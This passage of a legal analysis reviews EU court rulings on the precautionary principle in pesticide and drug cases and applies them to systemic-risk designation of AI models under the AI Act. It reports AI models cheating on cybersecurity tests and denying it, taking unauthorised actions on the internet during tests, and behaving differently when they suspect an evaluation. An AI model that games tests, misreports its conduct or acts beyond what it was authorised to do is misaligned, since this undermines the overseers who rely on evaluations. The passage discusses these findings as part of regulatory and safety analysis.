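Bailleux, a law professor who has also represented environmental campaigners, thinks the Court relied on conceptual distinctions to avoid a genuine review for manifest error. He is partly right, because a judge who says the committee should have considered clumping must already believe that clumping affects the result, which is itself a scientific opinion. Still, the distinction works tolerably well in this case, because everyone accepted that the particles clump and that density affects the calculation. The Court left the much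 harder question of the right density, given the clumping, to the scientists.

### When the authority permits the risk

The companies in these cases wanted fewer restrictions, but the same duty applies when an authority allows a dangerous product and someone else objects. In *Sweden v Commission* (T-229/04, 2007), Sweden challenged the Commission's approval of paraquat, a very poisonous weedkiller. The Commission had stated that there were no signs of paraquat damaging the nervous system, but nobody had assessed the published studies on a possible link with Parkinson's disease during the approval procedure. In a field study in Guatemala, one worker had absorbed 118 percent of the acceptable amount while using paraquat under the proposed conditions. The Court of First Instance annulled the approval.

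Sweden had an advantage because the legislation allowed approval only if the evidence showed that the substance would not harm people, so solid evidence that raised reasonable doubt was enough to prevent approval. Most products need no approval before sale, and for those products an objector would find it much harder to show that a law *required* the authority to intervene.

France lost a similar case after the Commission relaxed measures against brain diseases in sheep and goats, which France feared might pass to people. In 2011 the General Court held that the Commission could loosen precautions in light of new knowledge and had made no manifest error. The Court of Justice dismissed France's appeal in 2013.

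Leonelli compares the two cases and argues that the courts apply a "quantitative threshold". In her account, they will set legal limits on the authority's discretion, but they will not decide whether an uncertain risk is socially acceptable and worth running. In Sweden's case the legal limits were easy to see, since the legislation set conditions for approval and the worker in Guatemala had been exposed above a stated exposure limit. France mostly asked the judges to prefer its own level of caution.

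Leonelli considers this approach legally sound, but thinks it overlooks the political disagreement over which uncertain risks to accept, which is what the precautionary principle is about. Broad discretion protects a lenient authority as well as a strict one. Discretion and precaution both help an authority defend a ban that a company challenges as excessive, whereas a citizen who challenges an approval as too lenient can rely on precaution but must still overcome the authority's discretion. She concludes that regulators and legislators will have to make the principle effective, because judges can do only a little.

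Legislation is even harder to overturn. In *Blaise* (C-616/17, 2019), French activists faced criminal charges for damaging containers of Roundup, a glyphosate weedkiller. They argued that the EU's pesticide regulation breached the precautionary principle, partly because manufacturers supply the safety studies for their own products. The Court of Justice upheld the regulation but interpreted it strictly. Authorities must consider the most reliable independent research and may not automatically give more weight to the manufacturer's studies. They must also consider how the ingredients act together, and a few brief tests cannot rule out long-term toxicity.

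If authorities were not doing all this, the fault was theirs and not the legislation's, so the activists' challenge to the legislation could not address it. Leonelli uses *Blaise* to illustrate this problem.

Campaigners could later use the strict reading to challenge a particular approval. EFSA had reported three critical concerns about the insecticide cypermethrin. ClientEarth, an environmental law organisation, lists them as high risks to aquatic life, to honeybees, and to other insects and arthropods outside the treated fields. The Commission nevertheless renewed the approval in 2021, relying on measures to limit exposure. Pesticide Action Network (PAN) Europe, a campaign group, asked the Commission to reconsider and then sued. The General Court sided with the Commission in 2024, as EU Law Live's *General Court upholds approval renewal of cypermethrin despite identified risks* reported.

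PAN Europe won on appeal in December 2025. According to its letter to the Commission, *Key lessons from recent EU Court rulings on Pesticide Regulation* (2026), the Court of Justice faulted the General Court for not checking whether the protective measures were realistic. PAN Europe had particularly objected to an assumption that farmers could cut spray drift by 99 percent, according to its *EU highest Court declares toxic insecticide cypermethrin illegally re-approved*. The Court also required positive proof that somebody had assessed the long-term toxicity of at least one product containing cypermethrin. The Commission could not approve the substance first and ask for essential missing data later.

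Here the Commission rejected its experts' conclusion in order to be less cautious, whereas the Council in *Pfizer* had done so in order to be more cautious. Like the Council, the Commission had to answer its experts with evidence, in this case evidence that its measures would work.

### The glyphosate rulings

The EU approves pesticides for limited periods. If the authorities cannot finish a review in time, the Commission may extend the approval, but only if the delay is beyond the manufacturers' control. In December 2022 it extended glyphosate's approval by a year because EFSA's report was late. Aurelia Stiftung, a German bee-protection association, objected that the manufacturers had caused some of the delay by supplying incomplete data.

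The Commission answered that the application had been complete and on time, that requests for further information were normal, and that the volume of data showed that the applicant had been diligent. On 19 November 2025 the General Court ruled for Aurelia because the Commission had not examined what information was missing or how long the gaps had delayed the review. A manufacturer can meet every deadline and still cause delay by submitting poor data. Bayer, which had joined the case, argued that nobody had shown that better data would have made the review faster. This argument did not help the Commission, because it had misunderstood what it had to investigate.

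The judges decided the case on the causes of the delay. They did not rule on whether glyphosate causes cancer or on Aurelia's arguments about the precautionary principle.

The General Court ruled on two other pesticides the same day. The rulings all treat extensions of approval as provisional and exceptional, according to Agence Europe's *EU General Court rules against automatic extension of approvals for active substances*. One of the substances, dimoxystrobin, had received its seventh extension. PAN Europe, which brought that case, reports that the Commission must examine each substance individually and extend its approval only for as long as the review takes.

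The science matters much more in a separate case about the 2023 renewal of glyphosate's approval for another ten years. The General Court heard the case in April 2026. On 30 October, one of the claimants, the French association Agir pour l'Environnement, complained in *Glyphosate : une décision juridique portée disparue ?* (2026) that it was still waiting for a judgment.

### Who can sue over too little protection

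Sweden could challenge the paraquat approval because member states, unlike regions, never have to show that an EU act affects them individually. The Brussels region, which had banned glyphosate-based weedkillers, tried to challenge an earlier renewal of glyphosate's approval. The Genetic Literacy Project's *EU Court of Justice tosses Brussels lawsuit seeking to ban glyphosate weedkiller* (2020) reports that the Court of Justice refused to hear the case, without considering its merits.

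Private citizens usually fail for the same reason. Someone who drinks the water near a sprayed field has a real grievance but shares it with thousands of others, so the approval does not concern that person individually. The French activists reached the Court only because the national judge in their criminal trial referred their questions to it.

Environmental organisations have a better route to court. Under the Aarhus Regulation, they can ask an EU institution to review its own decision and then challenge a refusal in court. According to PAN Europe, a 2021 reform opened pesticide approvals to such challenges. Bayer argued that Aurelia could not use this route because beekeeping is not environmental protection. The General Court rejected this and read "environmental law" broadly, as any EU legislation that contributes to the aims of environmental policy. Even on that reading, groups that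 think a product threatens consumers or elections, for example, cannot use the route unless the rules they rely on also serve environmental aims.

The remedy is also indirect and slow. The court annuls the institution's refusal to review its decision, not the decision itself. Aurelia asked for a review in January 2023, the disputed extension ended that December, and the judgment came almost two years later. The court let the case continue only because the Commission was likely to make the same mistake again.

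If there is no decision to challenge, the claimant can only bring an action for failure to act. The claimant must first call on the institution to act. If the institution does not state its position within two months, the claimant has two more months to sue. The institution can usually end this procedure by replying, even with a refusal, which the claimant must then find a way to challenge. The claimant must also show that the law obliged the institution to act. That is very hard where the institution *may* restrict a product under the legislation, because it is then free to do nothing.

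An earlier judgment can supply the missing obligation, since an institution that loses must comply with the ruling. Aurelia relied on this in September 2026 when it brought an action for failure to act, alleging that the Commission refuses to implement the glyphosate ruling, according to its press release in APA-OTS's *Glyphosat* (2026). In November, Euronews' *La Cour de justice de l'UE somme la Commission* (2026) reported that the EU court had told the Commission to set a deadline for a ban on cages for farm animals. The Commission had promised in 2021 to propose such a ban by the end of 2023. A promise with a date gives judges a more definite basis for a ruling than a general duty to protect does.

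### Which failings are fatal

| Measure | Result | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of slimming drugs (2002) | Annulled | No new data since the earlier favourable decision |
| Approval of paraquat (2007) | Annulled | Studies nobody had assessed, and exposure above the limit |
| Limits on fipronil (2018) | Mostly annulled | No comparison of costs and benefits |
| Limits on neonicotinoids (2018, appeal 2021) | Upheld | New evidence of risk, and some attention to costs |
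| Pesticide regulation (2019) | Upheld | Strict duties already present in the law |
| Classification of titanium dioxide (2022, appeal 2025) | Annulled | No sign that the experts had considered clumping |
| Extension for glyphosate (2025) | Refusal to review annulled | No inquiry into the manufacturers' part in the delay |
| Renewal of cypermethrin (2025) | Refusal to review annulled | Protective measures not shown to be realistic |

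These cases are prominent rather than representative, so the number of annulments doesn't show how often authorities lose. PAN Europe lost another case in October 2025, over the rules for identifying unacceptable additives in pesticides.

In most of the annulments, the file contained no answer to a question that mattered under the legislation. The question could be scientific, such as how clumping affects density, or ordinary, such as who had caused a delay. Judges can identify such a gap without deciding a scientific question. The main exception concerns the slimming drugs, where the committee had considered the right questions but changed its answer to one of them on the same data.

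Judges tolerate many weaknesses in an assessment once the authority has addressed the question. In the neonicotinoid case they accepted unfinished guidance, missing data, extrapolation from seed treatments to sprays, and unquantified costs. They also allow an authority to choose a cautious interpretation that other scientists reject. But they do not accept an authority's assurance that it considered something if the file does not support it.

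Authorities may simply write longer files and reach the same decisions. There is already some evidence of this. PAN Europe complains that since the rulings on extensions, the Commission has proposed extending the approvals of many more pesticides and now gives reasons for each one.

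## Whether precaution applies to AI models, and what evidence can support it

No EU court appears to have decided whether the precautionary principle applies to decisions under the AI Act. The courts developed the principle in cases about things that people eat, spray or breathe in, whereas an AI model is software and the Act is an internal-market law that also covers harms such as discrimination. The best guide is therefore how the courts have extended the principle in the past.

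### Arguments for applying it

In the slimming-drug litigation, the Court of First Instance called precaution a general principle of EU law that requires authorities to prevent potential risks to public health, safety and the environment. The General Court repeated this in the neonicotinoid case. A general principle applies even where the legislation does not mention it. The judges in *Pfizer* interpreted the 1970 directive on feed additives in the light of the principle, although the directive was adopted more than twenty years before the Treaty mentioned precaution.

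A model that could help someone spread a virus would pose a risk to public health in the ordinary sense. It would be strange if the Commission could act against a feed additive before it had proof, but not against such a model.

The wording of the AI Act also helps the Commission justify precaution. Article 1 aims for a high level of protection of health, safety and fundamental rights, which resembles the Treaty wording that has extended precaution beyond the environment. The definition of systemic risk, which *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) quotes in full, covers "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The inclusion of foreseeable effects indicates that the legislature did not want the Commission to wait until someone was hurt.

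Teichmann (2025), in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, reads the Act as an attempt to reconcile precaution with proportionality by avoiding undue burdens on low-risk AI. This supports applying precaution to AI models only indirectly, because the passage concerns the Act's four risk tiers for AI systems, and the rules on general-purpose models work differently.

### Arguments against

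The Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty, which concerns the internal market, but this gives a provider only a weak argument against applying the precautionary principle, which comes from environmental policy. REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, also has an internal-market legal basis, and its first article states that the precautionary principle underpins its provisions.

But REACH also supports a better argument for the provider, that the legislature states the precautionary principle in a law when it wants the principle to apply. It did so for chemicals and pesticides, whereas the AI Act's provisions on general-purpose models do not name the principle. The Commission can reply that courts have applied the principle for decades, so its omission is weak evidence that the legislature meant to exclude it. The Commission would probably win on this point.

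The objection about types of harm is harder to answer. Toxicologists have agreed methods for measuring kidney damage in rats, but nobody has an equivalent for damage to public debate. Carnegie Endowment (2024) pointed out that precise standards are hard to write for discrimination, invasion of privacy and other nonphysical harms. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) makes a similar distinction between threats to life from AI in medical equipment or critical infrastructure, which are tangible and quantifiable, and threats to democracy and fundamental rights, which are more abstract and diffuse. The courts' definition of the precautionary principle mentions health, safety and the environment, but not elections or equality.

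Carey mainly objects that the Act uses systemic risk as a proxy for uncertainty about what these models will do, and leaves providers to fill in much of its content. Systemic risk in finance at least has well-documented examples, such as the 2008 mortgage crisis. Tech Policy Press' *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act* similarly objects that the Act treats a contested idea as settled, and adds that it does not engage with problems such as alignment and control. The latter claim is slightly overstated, since recital 110 mentions control and alignment with human intent, though no article defines them.

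In the working paper *Truly Risk Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which the technology industry group CCIA Europe supported, Ebers asks whether the rules on general-purpose models contradict the Act's risk-based approach. Maior, who writes about precaution and the Act, expects the European narrative to move from treating risks as absolute towards stressing AI's benefits. The legal test stays the same even if that shift changes what the Commission wants to do.

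Carey's criticism supports arguments both for and against applying precaution. Precaution suits a law that uses "systemic risk" to express uncertainty. But it also requires assessing a particular risk, and nobody can assess a category. To rely on precaution, the Commission would first have to name a harm, such as an untrained person using the model to make a nerve agent.

Judges would probably accept precaution where the Commission relies on a danger to health or safety, including attacks on hospitals or power grids. Applying precaution to harms to equality or democracy would be new. For those harms, judges might ask only whether the evidence supports the finding that the Act requires.

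### Careful examination applies either way

The Commission lost the Munich microscope case because it had not examined the matter carefully, even though the case involved no danger to anyone. The duty of careful examination comes from the principle of sound administration, so it binds the Commission whether or not precaution applies to AI.

If precaution applies, the Commission needs the scientific risk assessment that *Pfizer* requires. Even if it does not, the evidence must pass the *Tetra Laval* test. The difference would matter most when competent experts disagree. If precaution applies, the Commission could choose the more worrying of two tenable readings of the evidence because that choice protects people better. Otherwise it would need another reason, from the evidence or from the Act. In either case, it would not have to prove that a disaster was coming, because the test under the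 Act is risk.

### The four steps of risk assessment applied to a model

The steps that the court used for virginiamycin translate fairly well:

| Step | Question about the model | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | Can it do something dangerous, or does it do so unasked? | Tests of capability and behaviour |
| Hazard characterisation | How bad would the harm be, and how much does the model add to what people can already do? | Trials comparing people with and without the model |
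| Appraisal of exposure | Who can use it, with which tools and safeguards? | Terms of access, usage data, blocked requests |
| Risk characterisation | How likely and how severe is the harm, and how sure can anyone be? | A reasoned judgment that combines the other three |

Some of this evidence already exists for biological weapons. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a statement by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Amodei wrote that the company had seen concerning results in trials of how much its models help with biology, and had blocked potential attempts to misuse them for bioweapons. The trials are evidence about the hazard, and the blocked attempts are evidence about exposure because they suggest that some users are looking for this kind of help.

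Exposure is also the step a regulator can change most easily. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), about a model for designing proteins, notes that releasing a model can lower the barriers to developing bioweapons and that a typical remedy is to restrict who may use it. But exposure can also change unnoticed. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic revised one of its chemical and biological risk ratings for the worse after discovering an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests.

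### Where the comparison fails

Unlike titanium dioxide dust tested on laboratory rats, an AI model may behave differently if something in its instructions suggests that it is being tested.

People are exposed to most chemicals by accident, whereas a person planning an attack will look for a dangerous model, try many ways around its safeguards and share the ones that work. A regulator can therefore learn little from average exposure, since one determined user out of a hundred million may be enough to carry out an attack.

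The hazard also changes. A provider can connect the same model to new tools or let it use more computing power for each answer. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* reports that the latter, inference-time scaling, has helped improve models' capabilities. A test from the spring may therefore understate the capabilities of the product on sale in the autumn.

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains that the Act's rules on systemic risk concern capabilities that could have wide effects, and apply before anyone deploys the model for a specific purpose. At that stage the Commission has no use to observe, so it must forecast exposure.

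There is also no record from which to estimate how often the greatest harms, such as AI-assisted pandemics, would occur. A precautionary measure can still be lawful without such an estimate. The Council won the virginiamycin case without a figure for how often resistance would spread to patients. But it did have studies of each step by which resistance could spread, and the Commission would need similar evidence of how a model could lead to harm.

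### What capability tests can show

*A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's finding that evaluation techniques often fail to predict real-world performance. This can happen because a model's scores are inflated or because the test differs too much from real use.

A model that cheats on a test has not shown the skill the test was meant to measure, so its score may exaggerate the danger. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. AISI treats the rates as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some attempts. The cheating is also evidence about a different hazard, which is how a model behaves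 when it cannot easily do what it was told to do.

Tests can also understate a danger if the testers do not know the best way to use the model or if the test is too easy. The blog post on Anthropic's risk report notes that the company's best task-based tests of automated AI research have become saturated, meaning that models score too near the top for the results to show how much they have improved. A saturated test gives the Commission good evidence that a capability exists, but poor evidence of its extent.

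### Providers' reports and outside reviews

Anthropic's second risk report, published in August 2026, covers February to July. According to the blog post, the company raised its rating for harm from misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks the argument into separate claims and lists ways it could be wrong. For example, the models may have stronger hidden capabilities, or recognise tests more often, than the company believes. The report also includes a review by Claude, which is hardly independent because Anthropic develops Claude.

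A report like this is useful to an authority mostly for its evidence. The rating "low" combines an estimate of the danger with the company's own view of how much danger is low, and under *Pfizer* the public institution sets the acceptable level. According to the report, Anthropic had also updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons since the previous report. Anthropic may have had good reasons, but the Commission could not adopt the company's thresholds without forming its own view of them.

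Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on them.

Outside reviewers give some protection against a company's optimism. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed parts of both Anthropic reports. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. In their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk from misalignment was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less trust in Anthropic's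 safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

Those reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could test its reasoning but not verify its data. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted the text, but it did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The internal version contained examples missing from the public one, which led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

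METR had much better access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. The review agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

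Better access to evidence therefore made the review more reliable but also harder to check, because outsiders cannot tell whether the redacted material supports its conclusion. If the Commission relied on such a review, it would itself need to see that material, because it would have to explain to a court how the evidence led to its decision.

### Incidents and the International AI Safety Report

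Incident reports describe events that affected real people or systems, so they avoid the worry that a test was unrealistic. In 2026, Anthropic and UK AISI each reported that Claude models had taken unauthorised actions on the open internet during cybersecurity tests.

The weakness of such reports is that someone has to notice the incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company first searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents. That search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else of similar severity. The wider search makes its count more credible, but a rival that never searched would have reported no incidents.

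The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) is much more independent of the people it describes. According to the report, more than 100 experts contributed and had full discretion over its content, and the EU nominated a member of its advisory panel. It is the closest thing AI has to the World Health Organization meeting that the Council cited in the antibiotics cases. It can help to show that a type of danger is plausible, but it reviews the field and does not assess the particular model that the Commission wants to restrict. It also came out in February, before several generations of the models now on sale were released.

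Computer Weekly quotes the Report's conclusion that gaps in testing and safeguards "define the limits of what any current assessment can confidently claim". The Report also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which a government that waits for better evidence may act too late, while one that acts on weak evidence may choose a measure that does not work. The court in *Pfizer* left much the same choice to the institutions.

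### Models that suspect a test

According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the International AI Safety Report also warned that some models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. By December the problem had grown. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

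A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on that possibility. Anthropic measured something closer to acting on it by examining the internal activity of Mythos 5.2. Awareness of a test appeared to affect a substantive choice in 43 percent of the model's audit transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, another Claude model. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little idea of how the behaviour changed, or even in which direction. Without that information, readers cannot correct the audit results for the effect of test awareness.

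If a model behaves well while it suspects a test, it may not do so in real use, so reassuring results lose much of their value. Bad behaviour is harder to dismiss, although a provider could argue that the model misbehaved only because it thought no real people were involved. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined this argument after the UK AISI incident. It found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated, and often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The paper advises evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

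A court would probably let the Commission follow that advice, provided the Commission had considered the provider's explanation and recorded why it was unconvincing.

### One hundred clean trials

Suppose a provider gives its model 100 tasks in which the model could steal a password to finish sooner, and it never does. If the true rate of theft is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^100, which equals 5 percent when *p* is about 0.03. A rate above 3 percent would produce no thefts in 100 tasks less than 5 percent of the time. Statisticians call this 3 percent figure a one-sided 95 percent upper bound.

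The true rate may be zero or well above what anyone would accept. A model that steals a password once in every 100 tasks would pass this test 37 percent of the time. One that does so once in 10,000 tasks would pass 99 percent of the time. If customers gave that second model ten million such tasks a day, it would steal a thousand passwords daily. The provider would need about three million clean trials to bring the upper bound down to one in a million.

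The 3 percent bound depends partly on the trials being independent. If the provider had instead run 20 tasks five times each, and the repeats of each task always gave the same result, it would have only 20 useful trials and a bound of about 14 percent.

The trials must also resemble real use. Suppose that in 96 of the 100 trials the model considered that it might be in a test, and that this suspicion was enough to make it behave. Only four trials would then be evidence of how it acts when it does not suspect a test, and the bound would be about 53 percent. That is a worst case, since the suspicion may not have affected its behavior, but the provider could not use the 100 clean results to rule it out.

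The Commission could not restrict the model merely because the provider has not excluded a 3 percent rate. That figure comes entirely from the number of trials, and even a system incapable of stealing passwords would have the same upper bound after 100 trials. A restriction based on nothing else would apply the zero-risk test that the court rejected in *Pfizer*.

The Commission needs some positive sign of danger, and the 100 trials do not provide one. If it has such a sign from elsewhere, the clean trials do little to rebut it. Suppose specialists had shown that the model can break into hospital networks, and a credible incident report described the model using a password without permission. The Commission could then reasonably decide that 100 clean trials were too few to be reassuring, given the harm an attack on a hospital could cause.

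The UK AISI incident is an example of positive evidence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs. If the runs were independent, the true rate under those conditions was probably between 10 and 36 percent.

But UK AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models were off. The figure supports a finding that the model is hazardous without those safeguards, but it is much weaker evidence about a version that has them. If the AI Office could repeat the runs with the safeguards on within a few days, a court might well ask why it had not.

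### Relying on the provider's evidence

Almost all the evidence about a model comes from its provider or depends on the provider's cooperation, but it is still usable. Like the university in Munich, an AI company knows things that no outsider does, and an impartial authority has to take that knowledge seriously.

The Commission also has to consider that a provider decides which tests to run and which results to publish, and has an interest in reassuring results. As with the pesticide makers' studies in *Blaise*, the Commission should not automatically prefer the provider's evidence to independent research. Much less independent research exists on AI models than on pesticides, and most of it, including METR's, needs the provider's permission.

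Impartiality between companies matters too. Anthropic has published long risk reports, searched its own transcripts for incidents and let outsiders criticise its reasoning, so much of the evidence available against AI providers in 2026 concerns Anthropic. Its competitors' models may be just as dangerous. If the AI Office relied only on what companies had published, it would tend to restrict the most open company's models first, and that company could fairly ask whether the Office had looked for the same problems at its competitors.

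## Designating a model as posing systemic risk

A company that trains a general-purpose AI model with enough computing power takes on extra duties under the AI Act before anyone at the Commission has examined the model. With antibiotics and pesticides, an institution first had to make a decision about the product. The AI Act replaces most such decisions with a threshold for computing power, and the Commission decides individually only about models below the threshold and models whose providers object.

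### How a model acquires the status

The official text in the European Commission's *Article 51* classifies a model as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which evaluators should measure with benchmarks and other suitable tools. A model also qualifies if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations such as additions and multiplications). The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act from 27 July 2026 according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, did not change that threshold.

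Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so the duty can arise before the model exists. But according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, the Act covers only models placed on the EU market and excludes those used purely for research or development before then. A company that never intends to release its model in the EU can therefore reasonably argue that it need not notify the Commission.

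The provider may send, with its notification, "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the arguments are insufficient, the Commission must reject them and the model remains classified as posing systemic risk.

Designation in the strict sense is for other models. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. It can also designate a model that poses systemic risk if nobody notified it. The criteria, as reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the computation used in training and the kinds of input and output. The European Commission also mentions evaluations of the model's capabilities, its number of users, its scalability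 and its access to tools. Recital 111, as published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls for an "overall assessment" of the criteria, so a model can qualify without scoring high on each one.

The compliance guide *EU AI Act* lists the duties that systemic-risk status adds. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, comply with copyright rules and publish a summary of the training content. A provider whose model poses systemic risk must also evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and ensure cybersecurity.

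A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation six months after the decision at the earliest. The request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months to ask again. Article 52 gives no express right to a reassessment to a provider whose model is classified as posing systemic risk because of its training computation, even though the model may be far from the most advanced a year later.

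The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. It has issued guidelines on the scope of providers' obligations, and its research centre has published an external study of one possible criterion, model reach (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, 2025). In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large online search engines (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026), but it did so under a separate law, the Digital Services Act (DSA). Designation under the DSA depends on a service's monthly users, not on what the underlying model can do.

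### A model below the threshold

A hypothetical model has 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the parameters. Training this model therefore took 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is 63 percent of the 10^25 threshold. The Act's presumption does not apply, and the provider has nothing to notify. With the same number of parameters, the model would have needed almost 24 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

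The formula covers only the main training run, but the presumption in the Act depends on the cumulative computation used for training. If the provider later used another 4 × 10^24 operations for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for successes, the total would be 1.03 × 10^25 and the presumption would apply. The AI Office should therefore begin by asking the provider for the cumulative total.

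A provider might also try to stay under the threshold by presenting one model as several. Apple lost a similar argument about its App Store in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026). The General Court treated the App Store's versions for different devices as one service because they all connect app developers with users. A shared purpose is weaker evidence that two AI models are the same model, since two chatbots can do the same job without sharing any training.

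Suppose the model's total training compute really is 6.3 × 10^24 floating-point operations, and the scientific panel sends an alert that the model finds software flaws as well as much larger models do. The Commission wants to designate the model as posing systemic risk, but the provider says the panel chose tests that happened to suit the model.

As in the microscope case, it would have to find equivalence, because Article 51 asks whether this model's capabilities or impact are *equivalent* to those of models with high-impact capabilities. The Commission lost that case partly because it had not compared the instruments in the light of the university's work. A careful examination of the model would have to cover at least these matters:

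- how much computation and what data went into the training, including any answers from a larger model, which could explain why a small model performs so well;
- which models the Commission is using for comparison, on which tasks, and whether testers gave all of them the same tools and the same effort;
- how well the model does outside software security, since an overall assessment cannot rest on one favourable or unfavourable test;
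- who uses the model, in what products and in what numbers;
- whether the provider has changed the model since the tests.

The comparison is where I would expect a provider's lawyers to start, if the word "equivalent" is to mean anything.

The Commission describes designation as a way to capture models with an impact equivalent to "the most advanced models", and those change every few months. A model that matched the most advanced models of 2024 may fall far short of those of December 2026. In its decision, the Commission therefore has to name the models it uses for comparison and explain why they are the right ones.

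The Commission must also consider the facts as they stand when it designates a model. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) places extra duties on large digital companies that the Commission designates as "gatekeepers". Meta challenged its designation for Facebook's Marketplace and won that part of its case, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-1078/23* (2026) explains. On 31 July 2023 Meta had limited how many listings each user could publish, which removed the criterion the Commission used to identify business users. Five weeks later, the Commission designated Marketplace using data from the previous three years. The General Court held that the Commission should have considered the change, because judges assess an EU act on the facts at the time of its adoption. If our provider retrained its model in May to refuse certain security tasks, the Commission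 could not designate the model in June based on tests from March without asking what the retraining had changed.

The Commission would also need a record showing that people who know software security had examined the model.

### Hearing the provider and giving reasons

Article 52 does not mention a hearing before designation, but the provider is entitled to one. The same issue arose when ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, challenged its gatekeeper designation, because the DMA's list of decisions that require a hearing did not include the kind of decision ByteDance had received. According to the General Court of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court* (2024) in *ByteDance v Commission* (T-1077/23), an institution must respect the right to be heard even where the legislation does not expressly provide for it (paragraph 343).

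ByteDance met the Commission at least four times before filing its notification, received the Commission's preliminary views on 26 July 2023, replied a week later and had another meeting in August. The Commission still breached the company's right to be heard on one point. The two sides had discussed the implications of TikTok's lack of an "ecosystem" of connected services, but the Commission never told ByteDance that it thought the company did have one.

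The breach did not lead to annulment. A company has to show that, without the error, a different decision cannot be entirely ruled out, and the Commission's other reasons had assumed that ByteDance had no ecosystem. The provider of the 70-billion-parameter model would have a stronger case if the Commission withheld its main test of the model's hacking ability, because the designation would have little support without that test.

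In practice, the documents that are difficult to disclose will be about competitors. To show that the model is equivalent to a larger one, the Commission may want to use confidential results from the larger model's provider. It could disclose a summary to the smaller model's provider, or repeat the comparison with tests that both companies may see. If it can do neither, relying on other evidence would be safer than asking the smaller model's provider to answer a comparison that the provider cannot check.

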